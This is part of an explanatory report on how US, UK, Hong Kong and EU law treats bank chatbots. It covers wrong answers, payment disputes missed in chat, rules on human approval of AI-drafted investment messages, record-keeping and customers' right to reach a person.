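- A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who interpret it reasonably, on a point that would affect their decisions. A wrong loan rate easily qualifies. The bank need not have intended to mislead anyone, and careful testing beforehand is no defence.
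- A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid, and that benefits to customers or competition don't outweigh. This could cover a chatbot that keeps customers from stopping a wrong charge.
- A practice can be abusive if it materially interferes with customers' ability to understand a product's terms, or takes unreasonable advantage of their reliance on the bank. A chatbot that deflects every question about a fee might qualify even if nothing it writes is false.

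The same act requires large banks to answer customers' requests for information about their accounts in a timely manner. In October 2023, the CFPB issued the first guidance on this provision, then 13 years old, in an advisory opinion titled *Consumer Information Requests to Large Banks and Credit Unions*. Orrick's *CFPB Issues Advisory Opinion on Junk Fees and Customer Requests for Information* (2023) reports that the opinion objected to obstacles such as making customers deal with a chatbot that does not understand their requests or respond adequately. According to Financial Services Perspectives (2024), the CFPB had brought no enforcement actions under the provision by February 2024.

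The UK's Consumer Duty, which the FCA introduced in July 2023, is broader. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm. They must give customers information they can understand, provide support without unreasonable barriers, and monitor whether this is working. A chatbot that repeatedly fails to help a customer in debt can breach the duty even if it says nothing false. Customers can't sue a firm for breaching the duty, but they can complain to the bank and then, free of charge, to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The ombudsman's final decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it.

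### "I didn't make this payment"

A chatbot can also put a bank in breach of the law by giving a correct answer. Suppose a customer of an American bank opens its app on Monday 14 September 2026, finds a $240 transfer to a stranger and types, "I didn't make this payment." The chatbot treats the message as a payment query and replies that the transfer went through on 11 September. The reply is true, but the customer has probably started a legal dispute that nobody at the bank knows about.

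Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, a transfer that the customer did not authorise is an error, and the bank must investigate it. The customer can report it orally or in writing, up to 60 days after the bank sends the first statement that shows it. The report has to identify the customer and the account and explain, as far as the customer can, what is wrong. It does not have to contain the word "dispute". As the customer is logged in and has the transfer on the screen, those five words are very likely enough. The bank then has these deadlines:

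| Deadline | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| 28 September (10 business days) | Finish investigating, or provisionally credit the $240 and continue |
| 29 October (45 days) | Finish the longer investigation |
| 3 business days after finishing | Tell the customer the result |
| 1 business day after finding an error | Correct it |

For some payments, including debit card purchases, the longer investigation can take 90 days.

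The bank's one possible defense is in the official commentary on Regulation E, which lets a bank accept reports only at a phone number or address it has given customers, provided it has reasonable procedures for referring people who try another route. If the chatbot had replied with the disputes team's number, the bank could argue that the time limit had not started to run. That argument would be weak here because the chatbot in the example did not refer the customer anywhere.

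If the customer gives up, the first deadline passes without an investigation or a credit. If more money disappears months later, the bank may wrongly conclude from its records that the customer never reported the first transfer, and may refuse to refund the later ones. The customer can sue for the loss and for statutory damages of $100 to $1,000, and a court can triple the actual damages in some cases where the bank did not investigate in good faith. The bank has a defence if the violation was an unintentional error that happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. This defence is much easier to use if the bank's employees regularly search chatbot conversations for missed disputes.

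In the UK, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 require a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud.

The CFPB had described this weakness in *Chatbots in consumer finance* (June 2023), warning that a chatbot may recognise a dispute only if the customer uses particular words, and may then just repeat the information the customer is disputing. One customer complained of being told over chat that a dispute would be opened and a provisional credit would arrive within 48 hours. Neither happened. A second conversation produced the same promise and the same result, and the customer was on a third when writing the complaint. The complaint mentions "agents", so some of the replies may have come from people. Language models are better at recognising unusual wording, but they can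 make the opposite mistake of trusting the customer too readily, as many did in τ-Banking.

### The 2023 study and what became of it

The CFPB's main study of bank chatbots found that all ten of the largest US commercial banks used them, and that an estimated 98 million people, about 37% of the population, had dealt with one in 2022. Banks had a financial motive, since one estimate put the saving at about $0.70 per conversation. The CFPB found that chatbots could handle basic questions but became less useful as problems grew more complex. Some customers got stuck in what it called "doom loops", where the chatbot repeated itself and offered no way to reach an employee. One customer got stuck in such a loop on the day a credit card payment was due and expected a late fee.

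People complain when something goes wrong, so the complaints in the study show what kinds of failure occur but not how often. The study warned that language models would give inaccurate answers, but it based this on tests of public chatbots such as ChatGPT, not on banks' own systems. The complaints it quotes date mostly from 2022, before banks had put language models in front of many customers. None of them clearly involves generative output, and neither does the Air Canada case. These examples are therefore little guide to how a court or an ombudsman would treat a bank whose language model had invented a loan term.

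The CFPB stated in a footnote that the study created no obligations. The study had practical force because the agency might act on it, and that quickly became less likely in 2025. On 12 May the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025). The Federal Register notice (2025) lists the 2023 opinion on information requests, which has a passage on chatbots, and a policy statement on what counts as abusive conduct. The CFPB argued that some of its guidance went beyond the law and that it no longer needed the documents because it was cutting back enforcement. It said it might reissue some after a review.

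Enforcement fell too. The CFPB's *2025 Enforcement lookback* reports that the agency dropped 19 public enforcement cases between the end of January and December 2025. In another 22, it ended or changed an existing order or issued a no-action letter. It also closed about 40% of its pending investigations. According to its *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025* (2025), the agency closed 76% of its supervisory actions, nearly 1,500 in all, and significantly scaled down its examinations. Its leadership set a budget of about $279.5 million for the year to September 2026, less than half that of any of the previous four years (Covington's *Funding Haze and Deregulatory Pursuits* (2026)). That money was in doubt until a federal court ordered the agency in December 2025 to request its funding (Consumer Reports' *CFPB on “life support” one year after it was targeted for shutdown*).

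The CFPB now gives priority to fraud with identifiable victims and measurable losses. A chatbot that costs each of 50,000 customers a few dollars does not fit that description well.

A bank that stops checking its chatbot because the CFPB is less active still faces legal risk, because the statutes have not changed. Customers can still sue over a mishandled payment dispute without the CFPB's help. According to the withdrawal notice, other authorities can also act, including state attorneys general, the federal banking agencies and the Federal Trade Commission. The states' powers under the 2010 act are narrower against national banks, which include the country's largest. A later administration could also revive the CFPB's enforcement, and it might examine what banks did in the meantime.

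### Disclaimers and supplier contracts

Many chatbots carry a warning such as "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." The Air Canada case did not test whether such a warning protects a company from liability. The airline referred to terms in its tariff, which contains its conditions of carriage, but never gave the tribunal the relevant part, so Rivers found that it had not proved a contractual defence. In an email exchange reproduced by Daly (2024) in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, lawyers wondered what the terms were and whether they would have been enforceable against a consumer.

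A disclaimer probably helps a bank most against a claim of negligent misrepresentation, since a customer who has read a clear warning may find it harder to show that relying on the answer was reasonable. But the warning to check an answer doesn't specify where to check it. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told US senators that users need to take responsibility for verifying models' answers. That is a plausible demand for a general chatbot, whose answers people can compare with other sources. But a bank is the only authoritative source on its own fees, so the customer would have to compare the chatbot's answer with the bank's price list, and Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to do that.

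A disclaimer gives a bank much less protection against regulatory duties. US authorities judge deception by the overall impression a communication gives, and a general warning does not correct a specific false number. Customers cannot waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so a notice that "this chat cannot accept disputes" would not cancel the bank's duty to investigate. At most, a notice with the right phone number would help the bank show that it refers people properly. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a firm tells a consumer about its service becomes part of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when making a decision. The firm can qualify the statement on the same occasion, so a specific warning next to the answer may have some effect, but unfair terms do not bind consumers.

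The CFPB had planned to go further and ban certain terms from consumer finance contracts. It dropped the proposal in May 2025 (CFPB, 2025) and withdrew its circular on unenforceable terms the same month. Terms that were already unenforceable under other laws remain so.

A bank's contract with the model's supplier does not shift responsibility either, because the customer is not a party to it. Supervisors in both countries hold a bank responsible for work it outsources. The contract can only settle who bears the cost afterwards. If a bank refunds $2 million to customers and its contract caps the supplier's liability at $500,000, the bank pays at least $1.5 million. To recover anything, it may have to show that the error came from the model and not, for instance, from an old price list in the bank's own document store. Banks that rely mainly on a supplier's assurances, as most firms in the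 2026 UK survey did, may find that difficult.

The public mostly takes the same view. Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) asked 4,073 American adults who should be most responsible for fair and ethical use of AI in finance, and let them choose up to two answers. Financial companies were the most common choice, at 46%, while 29% chose the technology companies that build the systems and 15% chose consumers themselves.

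### Do customers trust bank chatbots?

Whether customers act on a wrong answer depends partly on whether they believe it. The ABA Banking Journal's *Survey finds many bank customers use gen AI, but don’t trust it* (2026) reported in September on a Deloitte survey of almost 2,600 US bank customers. In the survey, 79% trusted information on their banks' websites, while 49% trusted generative AI tools. The question covered outside tools such as ChatGPT, so the 49% doesn't apply to banks' own chatbots.

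People's trust in a bank seems to extend partly to its chatbot. Commonwealth, a non-profit, studied people on low to moderate incomes through interviews, field tests and a survey of 3,000 adults, according to FinTech Weekly's *Earning Trust in the Age of Generative AI*. Commonwealth's *Earning Trust with Every Interaction* (2025) found that 90% of respondents trusted their main bank somewhat or completely, and that a bank's branding increased trust in its conversational AI. People who distrusted chatbots worried more about irrelevant answers than about inaccurate ones. This makes it risky to rely on customers to catch hallucinations, which are usually relevant and fluent. It also weakens a bank's argument that a customer should have known better than to rely on its chatbot.

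Consumer Reports found that among people who knew they had encountered AI in a financial company's customer service chatbot, 36% felt positive about it, 42% felt negative and 22% had no opinion. Fraud alerts drew 70% positive views. Negative views outnumbered positive ones only for chatbots, and they were not a majority there, so the figures do not support the report's summary, which states that most people who encounter AI in financial services have negative experiences. About 65% of those who gave an opinion would be uncomfortable with a chatbot that could access their account and fix a billing issue.

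In a survey for TD Bank, 48% of Americans said that human review of AI-generated guidance would increase their confidence, and only 18% would trust AI to make financial recommendations on its own (American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice*). The 2,504 respondents answered online in February 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Banks still beat AI on consumer trust* (2026). They were giving opinions about a hypothetical review, and people may not notice or value a real one that makes them wait.

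*AI-Powered Virtual Assistants Struggle with Complex Tasks* (2026) reports that customers' satisfaction with their bank or card company's virtual assistant fell sharply when they used it to resolve a problem, dispute a charge or identify fraud. The research company JD Power surveyed 18,028 US bank and credit card customers for the study between January and March 2026. Only 28% of app customers used the assistant. Those who did were more satisfied with the app overall, by 18 points on a 1,000-point scale, but they were also younger and more comfortable with technology, so the assistant may not be the cause.

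## When must a person approve a message before a customer sees it?

Few rules require a person to read a message before a customer sees it, and those that do mostly concern investments. A bank in the US or the UK can let a language model answer questions about overdraft fees without an employee reading each reply, although the bank is responsible for any wrong answers. It has much less freedom to skip this review if the model recommends a fund.

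The strictest binding rule is a US rule that covers brokerage firms' mass communications and predates language models. Hong Kong's supervisors expect a human check on a wider range of AI output, but they set this out in guidance rather than a binding rule. UK law restricts who may promote or recommend an investment and leaves most of the checking to the firm.

### The American rule for brokers

FINRA regulates brokerage firms, so its rules don't reach deposits or loans, but most of the largest American banks own a brokerage firm. Its main rule on what those firms write to investors, FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, divides written communications, including electronic ones, into three classes:

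- A retail communication reaches more than 25 retail investors within any 30-day period.
- Correspondence reaches 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days.
- An institutional communication goes only to institutional investors, such as government bodies, large employee benefit plans and other FINRA firms.

Anyone who isn't an institutional investor is a retail investor, with or without an account at the firm.

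At a brokerage firm, a registered principal must approve each retail communication before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. The principal must also hold the right qualification for the product. For example, FINRA explains in its published answers to questions about the rule that a principal registered only for investment companies and variable contracts can't approve material about a business development company, a type of fund that lends to businesses, because such funds aren't registered as investment companies.

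A principal does not have to approve a retail communication in advance if the firm posts it on an interactive online forum, or if it neither recommends anything nor promotes the firm's products or services. Commentary on the day's markets and factual explanations of how an individual retirement account works are usually exempt. The firm may supervise exempt messages as it does correspondence.

For correspondence, FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires written procedures suited to the firm's size, business and customers. A principal must review messages under those procedures and document the review in writing. The firm must look for complaints, customers' instructions and anything involving their money or securities. It doesn't have to read every message before sending it, but if it doesn't, it must train its staff in the procedures and check that they follow them. Under the rule's notes, the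 principal may delegate the reading but remains responsible for it, and merely opening a message does not count as reviewing it. That standard is also useful for checking a model's drafts.

Whether a person must approve material before customers see it depends heavily on whether it is prepared or spontaneous. Suppose a broker's representative holds an online meeting with more than 25 retail investors and posts a file promoting a new mutual fund in the chat. According to FINRA, a principal must have approved the file beforehand, and the firm must file it with FINRA within 10 business days of first use. If the representative instead answers a question by sketching the difference between a bond and a stock on the shared whiteboard, the firm can review the sketch afterwards. A language model's reply resembles the sketch because it responds to a live question. But a chatbot can repeat a mistake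 in thousands of conversations, while a representative can hold only one meeting at a time.

### How FINRA applies the rule to chatbots

FINRA said in May 2024 that a chatbot's messages can belong to any of the three classes, depending on their nature and how many people receive them, and that the firm has to supervise them accordingly. The firm is responsible for the content whether a person or a machine wrote it.

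The 25-investor threshold is simple to apply to a scripted chatbot. If the firm expects to send a stored reply about its funds to more than 25 retail investors in a month, a principal approves that reply before launch. A language model words each answer afresh, so it's unclear which replies to count together. If each reply is a separate communication, it goes to one person and is correspondence, which a principal can review later. The model then gets lighter treatment than the scripted chatbot, even though nobody can read its replies beforehand. If replies with the same substance count together, the twenty-sixth in a month makes them a retail communication that a principal should have approved in advance. FINRA's guidance does not settle which way to count.

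A firm can avoid the need for prior approval by limiting its chatbot to factual information, however many people receive it. But customers' questions won't always stay within that limit. A customer might ask what an index fund is, which the chatbot can explain without promoting anything, and then ask which of the firm's own index funds is cheapest. The second answer may well promote a product.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (June 2024) reminds firms that existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, including AI features in products bought from suppliers. It creates no new duties. Under the notice, if a firm uses a generative tool to review employees' emails, its procedures should address the tool's reliability and accuracy.

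FINRA added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report, published on 9 December 2025, according to Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025). At the time, firms were using the tools mainly for internal efficiency, most often to summarise documents and extract information from them. The section, FINRA's *GenAI*, lists human-in-the-loop review of outputs among the things that firms "may want to consider". It includes regular checks for errors and bias under that heading, so the term seems looser here than in the FSB's definition, in which a person approves every decision. For brokerage firms, this review is a suggestion. The binding requirement is still the older one on retail communications, which applies whether a person or an AI tool wrote them.

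FINRA published the following year's report on 7 December 2026. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that 25% of member firms had told FINRA they use generative AI tools, double the share a year earlier. FINRA's main new AI concern in the report is agents that act with little or no human validation.

### FINRA's plan to drop mandatory approval

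The American rule may soon become much less strict. In July 2026, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposed letting firms decide which retail communications need a principal's approval before use. A firm would write its own procedures, based on factors such as:

- how complex the product is
- the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the communication
- whether it makes a recommendation or promotes a product
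- whether it appears tailored to a particular person or audience
- how the firm distributes it
- what problems earlier reviews found.

If the firm let some communications go out unread, it would have to train its staff, monitor whether the procedures worked and keep evidence for FINRA. Research reports for retail investors would still need approval before use. Content standards would also still apply, so a misleading message would be a violation even if the procedures allowed a chatbot to send it unread.

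AI is one of FINRA's two main reasons, alongside social media. Firms find it hard to tell which standard applies to AI-generated messages, and the speed and volume of these messages make prior approval harder. Some commenters also argued that mandatory human approval makes little sense if firms use AI extensively to review communications. For AI-generated text, FINRA suggests that a firm could consider the qualifications of the people who supervise or validate the tool. Experts would then approve the system and might not review the individual messages.

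How much would investors lose? FINRA accepts that some communications would get less oversight but expects no material loss of protection. Its own figures give a rough idea of how well the present system works. From 2023 to 2025, 593 firms filed the following retail communications because the rules required them to:

| Type of filing | Number | Not fully compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Filed before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
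| – of which by firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |
| Filed after first use | 172,898 | 10% |

A principal should have approved each of these communications before the firm filed it. FINRA's staff still found fault with one in ten of those that firms filed after first use, and with more than two-thirds of those from new firms. Some of the faults were technical, and nobody recorded how many worse ones the principals had already caught. Approval evidently misses a fair number of faults, even in material that firms prepare in advance and have time to read, though the figures don't show that it is useless.

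In response to the consultation, Gupta, a practitioner in quantitative finance, argues in *Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* that the question is whether a firm can demonstrate control over the system, not whether to require prior approval or risk-based supervision. This is largely right for chatbots. But it is much harder for an examiner to establish that a firm controls a language model than that a principal signed a brochure, and firms will naturally judge their own controls generously.

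Comments closed on 11 September 2026. FINRA would still have to file a rule change with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and until a new rule takes effect, a principal has to approve these communications in advance.

### Hong Kong's temporary check for banks

On 19 August 2024, the HKMA sent all the banks it supervises a circular with its guidance, *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The guidance builds on principles from November 2019 for older kinds of AI, and covers generative AI in customer-facing applications. It is much broader than FINRA's rule in one respect, because it applies whether or not a message concerns an investment, so it covers a chatbot that explains overdraft fees.

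Under the circular, banks should use a human-in-the-loop approach during the early stage of deployment, with a person controlling decisions so that the model's output is accurate and not misleading. As far as practicable, banks should also let customers opt out of generative AI and ask for a person to intervene in its decisions. A bank that can't offer an opt-out should let customers request a review of those decisions. The board and senior management remain accountable for what the system does. The bank should also tell customers that it uses generative AI and explain the limitations.

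The opt-out helps customers who don't want to deal with the model at all, while the review is a form of contestability and comes after the decision. (The EU has its own rules on when a customer can insist on a person.)

The meaning of "in the loop" is less clear for a chatbot than for a loan application, where an employee can make the decision. A conversation about fees is a series of replies, so keeping control might mean approving each one or supervising the conversation and interrupting when necessary. The stated aim of accurate output that doesn't mislead points towards approving each reply, because an interruption usually comes after the customer has read the mistake.

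The HKMA also didn't specify how long the early stage should last or what error rate would end it. A bank could reasonably decide when to end it based on what its reviewers find. If they check n randomly chosen replies and find no errors, the bank can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. Finding no errors in 300 replies would support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and finding none in 3,000 would support a claim that it is below 0.1%. The bank would also have to consider how harmful the remaining errors were likely to be. The result is only weak evidence about the supplier's next model, so a bank that switches models should probably treat the change as a new deployment and start again.

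Mayer Brown's *HKMA Enhanced Consumer Protection in the Use of GenAI by Authorized Institutions* (2024) says the HKMA "imposed" additional principles. These are supervisory expectations, not legislation, though "imposed" fairly describes how a bank will experience them.

### Hong Kong's standing check for investment advice

After the HKMA's circular, Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Monetary Authority Guidance on Gen AI Use in Customer-Facing Applications* (2024) predicted that other Hong Kong regulators would soon publish guidance. The SFC did so on 12 November 2024, when it sent its licensed firms a circular on generative AI language models. The circular took effect immediately, though the SFC promised to be pragmatic with firms that needed more time.

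The SFC asks firms to match their controls to the risk. It classes as high-risk any use of a language model to give investors or clients investment recommendations, advice or research. For these uses, a person should check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. The firm should also validate and monitor the model, and test whether rewording a question changes the answer. It should tell clients that they are dealing with AI and that its output may be wrong.

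Unlike the HKMA's check, this one continues after the early stage. It also applies regardless of the number of recipients, so a recommendation to one client needs the same check as a report to thousands. Under FINRA's rules, by contrast, a principal may review a message to one client after it has gone out. On paper, this check comes closest among the three jurisdictions to requiring a person to approve each output.

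Checking a message for factual accuracy covers only part of what makes advice good. A reviewer could confirm a fund's charges, past returns and risk rating, and still approve a recommendation to a retired client who will need the money next year. The SFC's code of conduct separately requires a firm that recommends a product to make sure it is suitable for the client. The code applies to banks that sell investments as well as to the firms the SFC licenses. To check suitability, a reviewer needs the client's file as well as the fund's factsheet.

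Like the HKMA's principles, the SFC's circular is not itself legislation. But the SFC can consider a firm's conduct when judging whether the firm is fit to hold a licence, so few firms would treat the circular as optional.

### Promotions and advice in the UK

In the UK, section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 bars a business from communicating a financial promotion unless the FCA or PRA has authorised the business or an authorised firm has approved the content. Breaking this rule is a criminal offence. A financial promotion is an invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity, which includes some borrowing and insurance.

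An authorised bank can therefore send its own promotions without anyone else's approval. The FCA's rules require promotions to be fair, clear and not misleading, and the bank needs systems and controls to make sure that they are. Many banks choose to meet this requirement by having a compliance officer sign off each promotion, but the FCA has no general equivalent of the American rule that requires a principal's approval.

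A company without authorisation, such as a start-up whose chatbot helps people choose investments, must by law have an authorised firm approve its promotions. The firm has to confirm that a promotion complies with the rules before approving it, and since February 2024 it has generally needed the FCA's permission to approve promotions for others. This procedure suits a web page or an advertisement but hardly suits a language model, because the firm would have to confirm that text complies before the model has written it. The start-up could become authorised itself or have the firm approve a fixed set of replies. It could also try to keep the chatbot from promoting anything, but that is difficult if the chatbot is meant to help people choose investments.

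The other important distinction is between guidance and regulated advice. For most authorised firms, investment advice is regulated only if it is a personal recommendation. Roughly, a firm makes a personal recommendation when it recommends buying, selling or holding a particular investment, and either presents this as suitable for the customer or bases it on the customer's circumstances. "Shares can fall in value, and people usually hold them for at least five years" is guidance. If a chatbot has just asked about a customer's savings and then says "You should move £10,000 of your savings into this fund", that is very likely a personal recommendation.

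A language model can easily cross this line. A recommendation can count as personal because of how the model presents it, even if the model has no information about the customer. The word "you" in a friendly sentence may be enough. A model trained to give helpful, direct answers tends to write sentences like that, particularly if the customer keeps asking what to do.

If the bank does give a personal recommendation, it must first find out about the customer's knowledge and experience, finances and objectives, and assess whether the investment is suitable. A chatbot that recommends a fund in its second reply has almost certainly not done this. The rules allow software to make the assessment, but automation does not reduce the firm's responsibility. So UK law does not require a person to approve automated investment advice.

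Since April 2026, firms with the right permission have been able to offer targeted support, a regulated service between guidance and full advice. The firm defines groups of customers in similar situations and prepares a suggestion for each group in advance. One group might be people with no expensive debts who hold far more cash than they need for emergencies, and the suggestion might be to consider a particular type of investment fund. The firm offers that suggestion to customers who match the group and tells them that it is not individual advice.

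Giving each group of customers a set suggestion suits a chatbot fairly well, because people can check the suggestions before launch. If a bank has 40 pairs of groups and suggestions, its specialists can check all 40, and the language model only has to identify a customer's group. It can still get that wrong, for example by missing a debt the customer mentioned earlier. It can also add a sentence that turns a general suggestion into a personal recommendation, so it is safer for the bank's software to display the approved text unchanged.

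### One recommendation, sent in three ways

Suppose an investment firm uses a language model to draft the sentence "This fund would suit you". The firm could put it in an email to 10,000 clients, an adviser's note to one client or a live chat reply. The table gives the main check in each case, assuming the American firm is a FINRA member, the Hong Kong firm has an SFC licence and the UK firm is authorised.

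| | US | Hong Kong | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to 10,000 clients | A principal approves it before use | A person checks the facts before it goes out | The firm makes sure it complies, by whatever process it chooses |
| Adviser's note | A principal may review it afterwards | A person checks the facts before it goes out | The firm assesses suitability first |
| Live chat reply | Probably review afterwards, but the rule is unclear | A person checks the facts before the client sees them | The firm assesses suitability first, possibly by software |

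The email is the easiest case. In the US it is a retail communication that promotes a fund, so a principal has to approve it, and the firm generally has to file it with FINRA within 10 business days of first use. A competent principal would strike out the sentence containing "would suit you", because the firm can't know that one fund suits 10,000 different people. The email could instead describe the fund, its charges and its risks, and invite clients to speak to an adviser. A British compliance officer should make the same change, partly because the phrase could turn a promotion into thousands of personal recommendations. In Hong Kong, a reviewer who checked only the facts might leave the sentence in, but the firm should remove it because of the suitability rule.

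Approval is very little burden here. If the principal spends 30 minutes on the email, that is less than a fifth of a second per recipient. Nobody is waiting for the email, so a day's delay does no harm.

If the firm has the model write a different email for each client, the principal would have 10,000 texts to read instead of one. It's also unclear whether these emails are one retail communication or 10,000 pieces of correspondence, and chatbots raise the same question. The firm could keep the benefit of a single approval by letting the model choose among paragraphs that the principal has already read.

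The adviser's note also suits a check before sending, in this case because a qualified person is already involved. The adviser knows the client, or at least has the file, and can see that a fund with a five-year horizon is wrong for someone buying a house next spring. Reading a short draft takes a few minutes, and a client who writes to an adviser does not expect an answer within seconds. The adviser's reading can serve as the check the SFC expects in Hong Kong, and can form part of the suitability assessment in the UK.

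In the US, no principal has to approve the note before it is sent, because it is correspondence. But it contains a recommendation to a retail customer, so the SEC's Regulation Best Interest applies. This rule requires the firm and the adviser to act in the customer's best interest and to have a reasonable basis for believing the recommendation serves that interest. An adviser who forwards the model's sentence without thinking has no such basis. The firm's procedures should catch at least some of these notes in later reviews.

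In live chat, the same check becomes expensive and slow. Suppose one reviewer takes an average of a minute per reply and 50 replies an hour arrive for approval. If both the arrivals and the checking times vary randomly, a standard queueing formula gives the average delay as

1 / (60 − 50) hours = 6 minutes

At 57 replies an hour the delay is 20 minutes, even though the reviewer can still just keep up. A customer who asks five questions at the quieter rate waits half an hour in total. More reviewers would shorten the wait, but they would sit idle for much of the day. One minute per review is also optimistic. To judge whether a fund suits the customer, the reviewer has to read the conversation so far and look at the customer's finances, and after that could write the reply with little extra work.

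Reviewing messages after they are sent removes the delay, but the review can come too late. A customer who reads "This fund would suit you" at 10:05 can buy the fund at 10:06. If a reviewer reads the chat at 16:00 and finds the advice was wrong, the firm can offer to reverse the purchase, but it must cover any fall in price to restore the customer's original position. A 3% fall on a £5,000 investment would cost the firm £150. The firm also has to find the conversation, and if it reviews a random 2% of chats, it has a 98% chance of missing any given bad recommendation.

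American rules allow the firm to take this risk, at least if the chat reply counts as correspondence, but Regulation Best Interest still applies to the recommendation. In Hong Kong, the SFC's circular effectively rules out an unsupervised chatbot that recommends funds. In the UK, the firm could build software that properly assesses suitability and recommends a fund without human approval. That would be an automated advice service, and a much larger project than adding a chatbot to a website.

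Most firms would do better to separate factual questions from requests for advice. A chatbot can explain what a fund invests in or how its charges work, and pass the customer to an adviser when they ask which fund they should buy. The adviser then checks only the replies that matter most. The main risk is that the software fails to recognise a request for advice and lets the model answer it. A customer can ask for advice without using the words "advice", "recommend" or "suitable", as in "Would you go for the cautious one if you were me?"

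### Records of prompts and answers

A firm usually has to keep a record of the messages it sends, whether or not it checks them first. In the US, FINRA confirms that its record-keeping requirements and the SEC's apply to AI-generated communications. SEC rules require brokerage firms to keep the communications they send and receive about their business for at least three years. In a customer chat, that generally covers both the customer's questions and the model's answers.

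For a retail communication, FINRA also requires the firm to record the dates of first and last use, the source of any statistics in tables or charts, and which principal approved it and when. If no principal approved it beforehand, the firm must record the name of the person who prepared or distributed it. With a chatbot's reply, it's not obvious who that is. The firm could name the employee in charge of the chatbot, but that person may never have seen the reply.

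FINRA suggests, without requiring it, that firms store logs of prompts and outputs and track which version of the model they used and when. These logs are more useful than they may appear. Since a language model picks its words partly at random, a firm can't reconstruct an old answer by asking the question again, and the supplier may have withdrawn that version of the model anyway. Suppose a client complains in March 2027 about a chat from the previous October. To find out what went wrong, the firm needs:

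- the whole conversation, with the time of each message
- the standing instructions the model had that day
- the documents that retrieval supplied, in the versions then in force
- the version of the model
- the name of anyone who approved or edited a reply, and the text before and after the edit.

A transcript would show that the chatbot quoted the wrong charge. The retrieved documents would show whether the model misread the current price list or correctly read an old one, and these faults need different remedies. Employees' edits to the drafts are the best evidence of whether human approval has any effect. An employee who approved 4,000 drafts in a month without changing a word either received excellent drafts or wasn't reading them.

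When an adviser asks a model for a note, edits the result and sends it to a customer, the firm must keep the note. Whether it must also keep the adviser's prompt and the discarded drafts is less clear, and depends on whether typing a prompt into software counts as a business communication. Keeping them is safer, although they may contain personal data that the firm then has to protect.

The bigger danger is an adviser who uses a private ChatGPT account on a phone, because the firm then has no log. In a series of cases starting in December 2021, the US SEC imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on firms that had failed to keep business messages, many of them sent from employees' personal phones.

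In the UK, the FCA's rules require a firm to keep an adequate record of the financial promotions it communicates. The minimum period is usually between three and six years, but records of promotions about pension transfers must be kept indefinitely. The duty doesn't cover promotions made in a personal visit, a phone call or another "interactive dialogue". A firm would be unwise to rely on this exception for chatbot conversations, which are interactive but, unlike visits, leave a written text that the customer can reread. A separate rule requires many investment firms to record phone calls and electronic messages about client transactions and keep them for at least five years. In Hong Kong, firms have to document why they recommended a product to a client, and the fact that a model suggested it would be a poor reason.

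US record-keeping requirements could become lighter for the simplest messages. In its July 2026 consultation, FINRA asked firms about difficulties in supervising and storing automated factual messages, such as account balances, price alerts and order updates. Those messages usually come from templates, so a firm can reconstruct them from the template and the account data. A language model's replies can look very similar to the customer, but the firm can prove their content only by keeping them.

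## When can a customer insist on a person?

Customers in the EU have the right to deal with a person in two situations. Before they buy certain financial products online, they can ask to talk to an employee instead of a chatbot. If a lender used software in deciding to refuse them credit, they can ask an employee to review the decision. These rights don't require a bank to check anything until a customer asks.

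American federal law has no general equivalent of either right. It does entitle a refused borrower to the specific, actual reasons for the refusal. A lender that uses a language model may find it hard to guarantee that the reasons it gives are the real ones.

### Talking to a person instead of a chatbot

The right to talk to a person comes from Directive (EU) 2023/2673, the European Parliament and Council's directive *amending Directive 2011/83/EU as regards financial services contracts concluded at a distance* (2023). It applies when the bank and the customer make a contract online or by phone without meeting. If the bank uses online tools to explain the product, the customer can request and obtain "human intervention" before signing. The preamble lists chatbots and robo-advice as examples of these tools. The right isn't limited to language models, so it also covers scripted chatbots.

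The employee has to use the same language as the written information about the contract. According to the preamble, the help should be free and available during the bank's business hours. If a customer complains, the bank has to prove that it complied.

After the customer has signed, the right applies only "in justified cases". The preamble suggests that these include renewing a contract, running into major difficulties or needing more explanation of the terms. Someone opening a current account can therefore insist on an employee, but an existing customer who asks the chatbot about a fee has a weaker claim. This is a large gap because bank chatbots do much of their work for existing customers.

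The directive also gives way to other EU laws that have their own rules on explaining a product. These include the laws on mortgages, investments and insurance distribution, which the preamble lists, and the consumer credit law. The right to insist on a person therefore seems to matter mostly for savings accounts, current accounts and payment services. A customer choosing a mortgage has to rely on a 2014 directive that doesn't mention chatbots.

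EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 19 December 2025 and apply it from 19 June 2026. In January 2026, the European Commission sent formal letters to 21 countries that had not reported complete national rules (Law Society Gazette, *EU unveils latest infringement package*, 2026). Germany's rules took effect on 19 June (PayTechLaw, *Remote Selling Law 2026*, 2026). Ireland signed its rules on 30 June and made it an offence to break them (Matheson, *Ireland’s new distance financial services rules*, 2026). A directive binds governments, not private companies, so a customer in a country without national rules generally can't enforce the right against a bank.

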